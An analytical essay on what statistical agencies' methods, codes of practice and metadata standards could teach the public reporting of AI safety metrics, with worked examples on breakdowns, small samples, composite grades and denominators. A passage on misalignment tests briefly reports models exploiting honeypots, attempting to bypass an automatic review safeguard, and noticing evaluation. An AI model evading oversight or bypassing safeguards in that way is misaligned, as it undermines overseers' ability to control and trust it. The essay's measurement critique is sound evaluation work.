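# What official statistics practice could teach public reporting of AI safety metrics

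## What do statistical agencies do, and what is an AI safety metric?

Official statistics, such as unemployment rates, inflation rates and census counts, are figures that public bodies produce under rules on method, independence and equal access. National agencies such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compile them, and governments, firms and voters use them to argue about how a country is doing. An AI safety metric is a published number meant to show how safe, aligned or dangerous an AI system is, or how often it causes harm. (An aligned system is, roughly, one that pursues what its developers and users intend.) These metrics are much newer than official statistics, and the companies that build the systems publish most of them.

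Almost nobody who relies on official statistics or AI safety metrics can recompute them, and someone powerful usually wants a particular result. Statistical agencies have worked on this problem for decades, while AI developers have worked on it for a few years.

### How an unemployment rate comes about

On 4 December 2026, the BLS reported a US unemployment rate of 4.0% for November, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the number of unemployed people at 6.9 million.

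The work starts with a concept. "Unemployed" could mean drawing benefits, or wanting a job, or having lost one. The agency explains in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* why it does not simply count benefit claims: benefits run out, and many jobless people never qualify or never apply. Its definition has three parts. A person is unemployed if they had no job in the survey's reference week, made at least one active effort to find work in the previous four weeks, and could have started a job. (People on temporary layoff who expect a recall count without having searched.) The rate is then

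unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100

The unemployment rate leaves retired people, students who are not looking for work, and people who have given up looking out of both the numerator and the denominator. The rate can therefore fall when someone stops searching, even though nobody has found work. To count as looking, a person has to do something like answer a job advert, since reading adverts is not enough. Someone who works fifteen unpaid hours a week in the shop of a relative they live with counts as employed.

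The Census Bureau then collects the data for the BLS. It divides the country into about 2,000 areas, picks about 800 of them, and samples about 60,000 eligible households there, or about 110,000 people. Each household answers for four months, drops out for eight and returns for four more, so about three quarters of the sample carries over from one month to the next. This overlap makes estimates of change more stable. Interviewers read out fixed questions about what each person did in the previous week, and a computer program assigns the person's employment status from the answers. Interviewers never ask people whether they are unemployed, and neither the interviewer nor the respondent chooses the category.

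Statisticians then weight the answers so that the sample matches independent population estimates by age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity and state. They also remove regular seasonal swings, such as the rush of young people into the labour force each June. Even this step involves choices. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note*, the agency seasonally adjusts four age-and-sex groups separately and adds them up, and adjusting the total directly would give a different number.

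According to the same note, the 90% confidence interval for the monthly change in the unemployment rate is about ±0.3 percentage points when unemployment is near 6%. This explains why the same November release was described in two ways. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) wrote that the rate "changed little at 4.0 percent", while the Associated Press, in Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), wrote that unemployment "fell to 4%". The BLS does not call a change a fall when chance in the sample could have produced it. It also publishes tables showing which changes are statistically significant, with an explanation of why a positive change is not always an increase.

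Release follows a calendar. The BLS has already set its dates through 3 December 2027, so a bad month cannot quietly come out late.

Agencies revise some figures after releasing them. Once a year the BLS revises the last five years of seasonally adjusted household figures. The payroll count appears in the same monthly report but comes from a separate survey of employers, and the BLS revises it sooner because some employers answer late. On 4 December the agency cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000. Some gaps are permanent. A government shutdown left October 2025 without household data, and the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* notes that nobody can therefore calculate the three-month change up to January 2026.

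Metadata is the published description of what a number measures, how the agency produced it and how readers may compare it. For the unemployment rate, the handbook entry in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey* covers concepts, data sources, design, calculation, presentation and history. Record-level data, or microdata, are the individual records from which a figure is computed. For the unemployment rate, each record holds one person's answers. Agencies limit what they release from these records, and *Verify and Protect Before You Trust* (Tam, 2026) describes the usual options. An agency may release only tables, publish a small random sample of records with the details made less specific, or provide an extract for one named project under agreed conditions.

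None of this guarantees a good number. *Federal Statistics* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the jobs report and found that response rates to the surveys behind it had dropped over the past decade. The BLS had studied how non-response affects the employer survey but had not released the results, citing limitations in the studies. The auditors could find this because they could compare the agency's conduct with its public standards.

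### Principles and codes

Those standards have an international root. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. In shortened form, the ten principles are:

1. Agencies compile useful statistics impartially and give everyone equal access to them.
2. They choose methods on scientific and professional grounds.
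3. They publish information on their sources, methods and procedures.
4. They may comment in public when someone misuses or misreads the figures.
5. They may draw on surveys or administrative records, weighing quality, timeliness, cost and the burden on respondents.
6. They keep individual data strictly confidential and use them only for statistics.
7. The laws and rules under which they work are public.
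8. Agencies within a country coordinate with one another.
9. They use international concepts, classifications and methods.
10. They cooperate across borders.

The UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* presents the principles as the global foundation for values such as integrity, professional independence and transparency. The principles are so general that a government could probably profess most of them while ignoring them. A code of practice addresses this by turning a principle into conduct that an outsider can check.

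The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) sets specific rules for equal access to UK statistics. Producers must publish a 12-month release calendar and give the exact date and time of each release four weeks ahead where possible. They release at 9.30am on a weekday unless the regulator agrees to another time, a rule that anyone can check. They keep a list of everyone who sees the figures before they are final, and they leave ministers' statements out of the release. Producers must also explain the nature and scale of a revision, warn users before they change a method, and supply a consistent back series where they can.

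This third edition of the code came out on 30 October 2025, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Refreshing the Code of Practice for Statistics*. It groups ten standards under the headings Trustworthiness, Quality and Value. The regulator assesses official statistics against the standards, accredits those that comply, and can withdraw accreditation. Organisations outside official statistics, including companies, can apply the code's principles voluntarily and join a public register. An AI developer could do so now, but the scheme only encourages members to publish a statement of how they comply, which is much weaker than an assessment.

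The European Statistics Code of Practice takes the same approach across many countries. It has 16 principles and 84 indicators, according to *Celebrating 20 years of the European Statistics Code of Practice* by STATEC, Luxembourg's statistical office, and all the authorities in the European system commit to following it. The principles cover institutions, processes and output. The code's basis in EU law is Article 11 of Regulation 223/2009, according to Insee's *The European Statistics Code of Practice*. National offices undergo peer reviews of how they apply the code. The current text dates from 2017, and Director-General Mariana Kotzeva mentions an "upcoming revision" in Eurostat's *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025), a report on the code's twentieth anniversary.

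### The kinds of safety metric

AI developers have no such common code, and their figures reach the public mainly through system cards. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document in which a developer reports tests of a model at release. The card for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, which also notes how frequent such documents have become. A safety framework is a standing document that sets out which dangers a developer tests for and how it will respond to given results. An evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests models or examines the developer's claims. For example, the research nonprofit METR tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic says METR's findings were consistent with its own.

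The simplest metric is the rate of harmful answers on a test set. Testers collect requests that a model should refuse, give them to the model, and calculate the share of answers that a grader judges harmful. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, kept a high rate of harmless responses to single-message harmful requests. It also reports a low rate of over-refusal, meaning refusals of innocent requests. The second rate is needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

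A related metric is how often a model refuses requests that use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get it past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement against OpenAI's own set of attacks, but it is weaker evidence about how the model would handle attacks that people have yet to invent.

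Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could do something hazardous, such as break into computer systems, so a high score is a cause for concern. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests. Refusals make these scores hard to interpret, because a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes, which gives an upper bound on capability. The LessWrong review *GPT-6 Astra* quotes this rule and suggests that it may explain the few large jumps in Astra's scores. Under this rule, a refusal can make a model look more dangerous on a capability test, even though it would make the model look safer on a harmful-request test.

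Other tests look for misaligned behaviour. The tester builds a situation that tempts the model to cheat, deceive or evade oversight (a "honeypot") and records how often it does. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, describing the system card, reports that Astra exploited honeypots much less often than Sol. In a simulated deployment across more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for severe misalignment, and it never tried to bypass an automatic review safeguard, compared with a rate of 5% for Sol. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It added that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested.

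Rates seen in real use avoid that difficulty, at least in principle, but outsiders can do little to check them. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* discusses a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that triggers in 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organisations, and reports that many people on Twitter confidently asserted that the true rate must be far higher. Some published results come from tests that use real requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes tests on challenging requests taken from production. Because OpenAI chose hard requests, the failure rate on them is not the rate that users experience.

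The last type of metric is the incident count, which tallies past harms or near misses. The best-known source is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that takes submissions from anyone. Incidents can also change a developer's judgement without being counted. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

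Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of AI safety metrics concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 81% test only for already defined risks, 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, and only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm.

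Their more basic objection is that a failure rate on a test does not measure the rate of harm in the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of the harmful requests in a test. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, and the test resembles those requests, the model will produce 20 harmful answers per million requests. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, it will produce two, even though its test score is the same. Yu and colleagues made this kind of calculation and found that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in implied risk.

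### Whose population is it?

A statistical agency usually measures a population it does not control, whereas an AI developer usually tests its own product. The BLS cannot lower the unemployment rate by hiring people, and it can survey the same population again next month. Interviewers for the household survey do not decide who counts as unemployed. A developer can retrain the model, rewrite the test or move the release date, and it may replace the model within months. Often it also writes the test requests, defines "harmful", chooses the grader and decides which results to publish.

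This difference also affects margins of error. The ±0.3-point margin on the unemployment rate is meaningful because the Census Bureau samples households from a defined population, civilians aged 16 and over living outside institutions. Test prompts are rarely a random sample from a defined population. A developer can compute a margin of error for more prompts of the same kind, but it does not cover the difference between those prompts and what users type. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend calling such a result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability".

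Developers can repeat a measurement more easily than statistical agencies can. An agency cannot go back and interview 60,000 households about October 2025, but a developer that has kept a model and its test set can rerun the test as often as it likes and save every transcript (the full record of a run, with prompt, output and score). It also has no respondents who might get tired or refuse to take part. But easy repetition also lets a developer run a test many times and publish only the best result, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell whether that happened.

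## How should a headline safety figure break down into parts?

A headline figure is the single total or average that people quote. A breakdown gives the same measure for each part and the weights needed to recompute the headline figure. A list of parts without weights is still useful, but nobody can check that the parts add up to the headline figure or work out which part made it change.

### How a price index does it

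The consumer price index (CPI) is probably the most familiar weighted average in official statistics. The BLS collects prices for a large sample of goods and services, sorts them into categories such as rent, petrol and medical care, and calculates a price change for each category. It then weights each category by its share of household spending, which it gets from a separate survey, so rent counts for far more than postage.

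A category's contribution to inflation is its weight times its price change. In an invented example, housing makes up 40% of spending and rises in price by 5%, food makes up 20% and rises by 2%, and everything else makes up 40% and rises by 1%. The contributions are 2.0, 0.4 and 0.4 percentage points, so inflation is 2.8%. The BLS prints weights, price changes and contributions side by side in its monthly release, so readers can see that a large jump in egg prices had little effect on inflation, or that rent explains most of a rise.

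The BLS also holds the index's basket fixed between weight updates. If households switch from beef to chicken, their bills fall, but this saving does not lower the index. When the BLS brings in new weights, which it now does every year, it links the new series to the old one so that the change in weights does not itself move the index.

A harmful-answer rate follows the same arithmetic:

R = Σ w_k p_k

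Here p_k is the violation rate in category k (the share of its prompts that draw a harmful answer), w_k is the category's weight, and the weights sum to one. A fixed-basket price index holds its weights constant, but a developer can change the model and the mix of prompts at the same time, and both changes affect R.

### When the mix moves the headline

In this invented example, a developer tests a model on everyday prompts and high-risk prompts at two successive releases.

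| | Weight, first release | Rate, first release | Weight, next release | Rate, next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts | 0.5 | 1% | 0.9 | 2% |
| High-risk prompts | 0.5 | 9% | 0.1 | 12% |
| Headline | | 5% | | 3% |

The headline improves by 2 points, although the model got worse on both kinds of prompt. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. An exact formula separates the two causes:

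ΔR = Σ w̄_k Δp_k + Σ p̄_k Δw_k

Δ means the change between the two releases, and a bar means the average across them. The formula leaves no remainder because the change in any product w × p equals the average w times the change in p, plus the average p times the change in w. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa described this kind of split in her 1955 paper, *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates*.

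- Rates: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = +1.6 points
- Mix: 1.5 × 0.4 + 10.5 × (−0.4) = −3.6 points

The two parts add up to −2 points. A developer could also hold the weights fixed, as a price index does. The rate then rises from 5% to 7% with the old weights and from 1.8% to 3% with the new ones. The model looks worse either way, and the 1.6 points are the average of those two increases.

A shift in the mix can reflect a real change in usage. If users do send fewer high-risk prompts than before, 3% is a fair estimate of how often they now get a harmful answer, but it isn't evidence that the model improved. The formula gives the same result whether a weight changed because usage changed or because someone rewrote the test. It also assumes that each category contains the same kinds of prompts at both releases. If the high-risk prompts were harder at the second release, part of the 3-point rise in that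 row is also a mix shift, within the category.

A price index can weight each category by the money spent on it, but a safety metric has no equivalent. If a developer averages over all its test prompts, each category's weight depends on how many prompts staff happened to write for it. Weighting by real usage is more meaningful, but it nearly erases rare dangers. If one request in 100,000 concerns biological weapons, a model that helps every time adds only 0.001 percentage points to the headline figure.

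Weighting by severity would fix this if anyone had a good scale. Yu and colleagues found 36 safety benchmarks that distinguish degrees of harm, but only 14 had a principled justification for the levels. They tried using money as a common unit, and estimated the annual liability of a medium-sized platform at roughly $10,000 under typical assumptions about severity. This approach may be reasonable for everyday harms, but it is hard to see how to price a small chance of a catastrophe. It is safer to keep catastrophic categories out of the average and publish the rates of the others so that readers can apply their own weights.

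### What small cells cost

Every extra cut leaves fewer prompts in each cell. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, and the trials are independent, the standard error of a rate measured on n prompts is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The measured violation rate falls within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time, as long as there are enough prompts to produce a fair number of failures. Suppose a developer has 3,360 prompts, spread evenly over 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the true violation rate is 3% in every area and language.

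| Level of breakdown | Prompts per cell | Standard error (points) | Standard error as a share of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 3,360 | 0.29 | 10% |
| One language | 480 | 0.78 | 26% |
| One policy area | 210 | 1.18 | 39% |
| One policy area in one language | 30 | 3.11 | 104% |

At the finest level, about 45 of the 112 cells would show no failures, purely by luck, and a reader might mistake them for the safe ones. The standard error formula makes this worse because it gives zero when the measured rate is zero.

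When a test finds no failures, the rule of three is the usual way to put an upper limit on the true failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 95% confidence, no failures in 300 trials therefore puts the true rate below about 1%, while no failures in 30 trials only puts it below about 10%.

Statistical agencies have long flagged or withheld estimates that are too unreliable. In many of its surveys, Statistics Canada prints an "E" (use with caution) beside an estimate whose standard error exceeds roughly a sixth of the estimate, and withholds the estimate if the standard error exceeds roughly a third of it. The US National Center for Health Statistics generally suppresses a proportion based on fewer than 30 people. (Agencies also withhold figures to protect confidentiality, which is a separate problem.)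 Under the Canadian rule, the whole-test figure in the table would appear unmarked, the language figures would carry an "E", and all finer figures would be withheld.

Applying that suppression rule directly to safety metrics would be a mistake, because better models would have more blank cells. For rare events, the standard error as a share of the rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so a cell needs around nine failures to be published. It makes more sense to print the count and an upper limit, such as "0 of 30, below about 10%", and to flag the cell as weak.

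Developers can also make the estimates for weak cells more precise by testing many more high-risk prompts than the headline weight requires, then weighting the results back down in the headline, as agencies do when they oversample small groups. With 1,000 prompts of each kind at the second release, the standard error would be about 0.4 points for the headline rate of 3% and about 1 point for the high-risk rate of 12%.

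Anthropic's new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios, each generating ten conversations. If the conversations within a scenario tend to go the same way, the 160 conversations carry much less information than 160 independent ones would. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the 160 conversations carry about as much information as 29 independent ones.

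Comparing many cells also turns up differences that are due only to chance. Someone who compares 112 cells between two releases, using the usual 5% test, should expect five or six "significant" changes even if nothing changed. A developer should therefore name the few cells it cares most about before it sees the results.

### What two system cards allow a reader to rebuild

Most developers could break their figures down much further before having too many cells. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, covers single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The main result is one number: 94.67% (± 0.73%) of answers were harmless when testers reached the model through the API, the interface for software developers, with no system prompt (standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation). On the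 consumer site claude.ai, whose system prompt includes safety instructions, the rate was 99.53%.

Fable 5.1 did 1.67 points worse than the earlier Opus 5 on the API but 0.99 points better on claude.ai, so which model looks safer overall depends on how harmful requests are divided between the two channels. Opus 5 would look safer if more than about 37% of them came through the bare API, and otherwise Fable 5.1 would. Both rates leave out the additional safeguards that Anthropic runs in production, so neither is the rate users experience.

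Anthropic attributes most of the API gap with Opus 5 to requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. A price statistician would want this kind of breakdown, but with numbers. Without the weight of each area, readers can't tell how large the problem is. If all 16 areas count equally, "most of" 1.67 points means that the harmless rate for illegal substances was more than 13 points lower than for Opus 5. If that area makes up a quarter of the test, a difference of just over 3 points would be enough.

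The gap may also be less alarming than it looks. Anthropic says that its grading is deliberately conservative, and that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use while giving procedural detail, such as how to make an injection safer. A breakdown by severity would separate those answers from the worse ones.

These results don't include separate rates for the seven languages, and the sample may be too small to support a full cross-table. Anthropic's caption doesn't define ±. By the simple binomial formula, ± 0.73% implies about 3,600 independent answers if it is a 95% margin, and about 950 if it is one standard error. A full cross-table would have 112 cells, with an average of roughly 32 answers per cell in the first case and eight in the second. A separate rate for each language would still be feasible, and would show whether the model is much easier to misuse in Hindi than in English.

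Some of the margins of error fail near 0% and 100%. For child safety, the single-request rate is 99.90% (± 0.15%), a range that extends above 100%. The API over-refusal rate is given as 0% with no margin, and a reader would need the number of prompts to calculate an upper limit with the rule of three.

The largest differences appear when Anthropic separates single requests from longer conversations:

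| Fable 5.1, share of acceptable results | Single request, API | Conversation, API | Single request, claude.ai | Conversation, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% | 100% | 94% |

A headline figure based on single requests would miss this weakness almost entirely. But the columns are not parts of one total. A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, so a longer one has more chances to fail. If each of ten replies has an independent 2% chance of going wrong, the conversation has an 18% chance of failing. Anthropic also uses a different rubric for each risk area and warns against comparing conversation scores across areas. The 60% has a margin of ± 14 points, so the improvement on Mythos 5's 54% could be noise.

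Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, says in its summary that the model's overall performance on these tests was broadly comparable to that of Opus 5, but the parts moved in different directions. In longer conversations, the model improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. On single requests it did slightly worse, again mainly because of illegal substances. The same category was therefore weak in two consecutive cards, which is the sort of pattern a breakdown should reveal. The summary gives only the direction of these changes, not their size.

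OpenAI arranges its card for GPT-6 Astra partly by situation, with separate tests for challenging prompts, users under 18, agentic tasks and images, and for static and multi-turn jailbreaks. Anthropic uses different categories. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and found that developers often test different things. Even when two developers report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, subsets of tasks or settings. A short list of shared categories would probably be more useful for comparing companies than a long list specific to each company.

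### Should anyone add it all up into a grade?

The cards and supporting documents that Campsie and colleagues collected came to about 476,000 words, so there is a reasonable case for a summary. A composite score goes further than a headline rate because it combines things that have no common unit. The best-known example in AI safety is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on large-scale risks from technology. The July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades in the domains they know. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the US scale, where A is 4.0, C is 2.0 and F is 0. It then averages the experts' grades within each domain and averages the six domains with equal weight.

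| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Z.ai | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | F | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | D− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | D | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | D− (0.88) | F (0.65) |

The standard guide to composite scores is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It acknowledges that they condense a complicated subject, let people follow progress and draw public attention. It also warns that a badly built composite encourages simplistic conclusions and can hide serious failings in one dimension. Its main remedy is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the weights, dropping a component or averaging differently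 to see whether the ranking changes.

The top of the index survives well. Anthropic's letter is at least as high as every other company's in all six domains, so almost any choice of weights leaves it first. Lower down, the order is fragile. Z.ai is fifth and xAI seventh, with a gap of 0.23, and current harms accounts for most or all of it. Without that domain, Z.ai would score between 0.66 and 0.72 and xAI between 0.64 and 0.78, so the scorecard does not settle which of them is ahead. (These are ranges because the institute rounds grades down: 2.66 is closer to a B−, at 2.7, than to the C+ that Anthropic received. The calculation assumes that it treats domain grades the same way.)

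Rounding down also affects the trend. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, only 0.02 short of a C+. The scorecard shows a C+ on risk assessment for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although the Future of Life Institute writes that OpenAI now leads in that area.

Changes in grades over time have the same problem as the invented 5% and 3%. xAI dropped from D to F. Between the two editions, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, a new expert joined the panel, and xAI did not return the institute's survey. Experts choose their own weights within a domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of xAI's fall came from worse conduct, thinner evidence, or a different mix of indicators and experts. The institute also acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so a low grade can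 mean poor practice or poor transparency.

Averaging also lets a high grade in one area make up for a low grade in another. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps to offset its D+ for existential safety, yet publishing a good document about a risk does little to reduce the risk. The OECD and JRC handbook discusses geometric averaging, which multiplies the components, so one very low score pulls the overall score down sharply. But if an F counts as zero, six of the nine companies would score zero overall because of existential safety alone, and Meta, currently fourth, would tie with Mistral, currently last.

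For a safety index, the plain average is probably tolerable as an introduction to the evidence but a poor basis for any decision. The institute publishes its grading sheets, so a determined reader can look up the evidence the experts saw. Adding numeric domain scores to the scorecard and publishing the spread of the experts' grades without names would take almost no effort and would let readers run the sensitivity checks properly.

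## What must accompany a number before readers can interpret it?

If one developer reports that 95% of its model's answers were harmless and another reports 97%, readers can't compare the figures without knowing what each developer counted. Statistical agencies supply this information as metadata. Barānova, of Latvia's statistics office, says metadata should contain enough information for users to decide whether the figures suit their purpose.

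### The European form

Statistical offices in the EU describe their figures under a common list of headings, the Single Integrated Metadata Structure (SIMS). It replaced two overlapping forms, one for users of statistics and a more detailed one on quality for producers. According to a European Commission handbook, the European statistical system combined them in 2013 to simplify reporting. SIMS has 19 main headings (Morente-Oria, *SIMS*, 2025), and a 2023 Commission recommendation invites member states to use them.

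The list opens with a contact and the date of the last update. The next heading, statistical presentation, is the most important for interpretation. It covers the definitions, the classification, the statistical unit (the thing counted, such as a person or a firm), the population, and the series' area and years. The unit of measure and the reference period have their own headings. The headings after these cover the office's legal mandate, confidentiality rules and release policy, how often it publishes, and where readers can find the figures.

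Another group of headings covers quality: how the office manages it, whether the figures meet users' needs, how accurate and punctual they are, how well they compare across countries and over time, and how much money and respondents' time they take to produce. Under accuracy, the office reports sampling error separately from non-sampling error, which includes people missing from the sampling list, misunderstood questions, refusals to answer and processing mistakes. The final headings cover revisions, data sources and processing, and any other comments.

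SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange) is the technical standard that lets computers exchange these descriptions. It gives each concept a fixed identifier, so software at Eurostat can find the unit of measure in a file from Latvia or Portugal without anyone reading the file. According to the SDMX guidelines, an institution can send the same message to several others, which reduces the work of reporting. SDMX guarantees only that an entry is in the expected place, so a definition can still be vague.

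The BLS's published documentation on the unemployment rate fits the same headings, although the BLS doesn't file European reports. The table shows some of those entries alongside Anthropic's harmless-answer rate of 94.67% for Fable 5.1.

| Field | US unemployment rate, November 2026 | Harmless-answer rate, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | No job in the reference week, an active search in the previous four weeks, and able to start work | Answers to harmful requests that a deliberately conservative grader accepts as harmless |
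| Statistical unit | One person | One answer to a single request |
| Population | Civilians aged 16 and over living outside institutions | Anthropic's test requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages |
| Unit of measure | Unemployed people as a percentage of the labour force | Harmless answers as a percentage of all answers |
| Reference period | One week in November | The model at release |
| Data collection | Interviews covering about 60,000 eligible households | Requests through the API, with no system prompt and without the extra production safeguards |
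| Sampling error | About ±0.3 points on the monthly change, at 90% confidence | ±0.73 points, with no confidence level in the caption |
| Non-sampling error | Response rates have fallen over the past decade | Some flagged answers discouraged drug use while giving procedural detail |
| Release policy | Calendar published about a year ahead | Published with the model |

Most of the AI entries fit the form quite well. The weak one is the population entry, which lists topics and languages rather than defining a set of real requests. An AI version of the form would also need entries that no labour survey has, such as the exact model version, the tools the model could use, its reasoning effort (how much it works on a problem before answering) and the grader version.

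### A percentage of what?

The unit of measure looks like the dullest entry on the form, but it's easy to get wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) has a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. It counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions (the model declines to answer), and defines a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained)

In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. This means that, of the questions the model did not get right, it answered 59% wrongly and abstained on the rest. A reader could easily think that 59% of all its answers were false. If the model got 600 of 1,000 questions right (an invented figure), the other 400 would consist of 236 wrong answers and 164 abstentions.

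| Denominator | Calculation | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 236 ÷ 400 | 59% |
| Questions it attempted | 236 ÷ 836 | 28.2% |
| All questions | 236 ÷ 1,000 | 23.6% |

All three percentages are legitimate. The 59% describes what the model does when it doesn't know, the 28.2% matters to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, and the 23.6% is how often a person asking these questions would get a false answer.

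The choice of denominator can even reverse a trend. If a new version made the same 236 mistakes but correctly answered 100 of the questions on which the old one abstained, its hallucination rate would rise from 59% to 79%, because the denominator would shrink from 400 to 300. Its error rate on attempted questions would fall from 28.2% to 25.2%. The new version would be better, but a headline based on its hallucination rate would say it had become much worse.

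An accuracy figure reported without abstentions can hide a large difference in error rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on factual questions. The older o4-mini was right slightly more often than gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24% against 22%. But o4-mini abstained on only 1% of questions and was wrong on 75%, while the newer model abstained on 52% and was wrong on 26%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper behind Artificial Analysis's test, therefore proposes an index that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention. Any of these measures is defensible, and a developer that publishes the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions lets readers calculate all of them.

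Sometimes a reader can tell which model gives more wrong answers without knowing the counts. Artificial Analysis lists a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so Argon's wrong answers can't exceed 4% of all questions. GPT-6.2 Astra must give more wrong answers than Argon unless it answers over 93% of the questions correctly. This comparison assumes that both results come from the same version of the test, so the metadata should also record the version.

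### How much do published AI results document?

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) designed a form for AI test results and measured how much of it can already be filled in from public information. They screened 748 papers, kept 52 that proposed ways to evaluate AI or report the results, and extracted 730 recommendations. They sorted these by stage: designing the test, preparing to run it, running it, maintaining it and publishing the results. They also interviewed evaluators and policy staff about what they need to know before relying on a score. The working version of the form has 28 fields.

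Their form gives each score an address with five levels:

- **Family:** related tests, such as the MATH group of mathematics tests.
- **Composite:** a collection that someone publishes together, such as the Artificial Analysis index.
- **Benchmark:** one test with its own data and scoring method, such as MATH-500.
- **Split:** a part of the test, such as advanced problems or, in a safety test, one category of risk.
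- **Metric:** the scoring rule, such as accuracy.

In the statement "GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH", the number is the accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported on the advanced problems in MATH-500. Including these details with the score keeps readers from comparing it with a score on a different part of the test.

The scores come from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public collection of test results. A record lists the model, the organisation that ran the test, the software and its version, the copy of the dataset, the metric with its minimum and maximum, the score and the settings. Reuel and colleagues then attach a separate description of the AI benchmark, which another program generates from papers and dataset pages.

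In one of their own examples, the record gives the model Kimi K2 Thinking a score of 0.8434 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the attached description lists 448 questions for GPQA. Both are accurate, but Diamond is a subset of 198 questions, and the score matches 167 correct answers out of 198. Someone who used 448 would calculate a standard error of 1.7 percentage points instead of 2.6.

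The audit covered 5,816 models, 635 AI benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the minimum settings needed to rerun the test. Most tests have only two such settings, the maximum length of the output and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the developers' records contained none of these settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

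However, "missing" here means missing from the database. The pipeline takes many results from leaderboards, so it may lack settings that a developer gave in an appendix. Some reasoning models, including GPT-5, don't let API users choose a temperature. The test is therefore too harsh on some results. It is also too lenient on others, because a result with both settings can still lack the prompt. The 96.5% is good evidence that scores circulate without their settings, but weaker evidence that developers never disclosed them.

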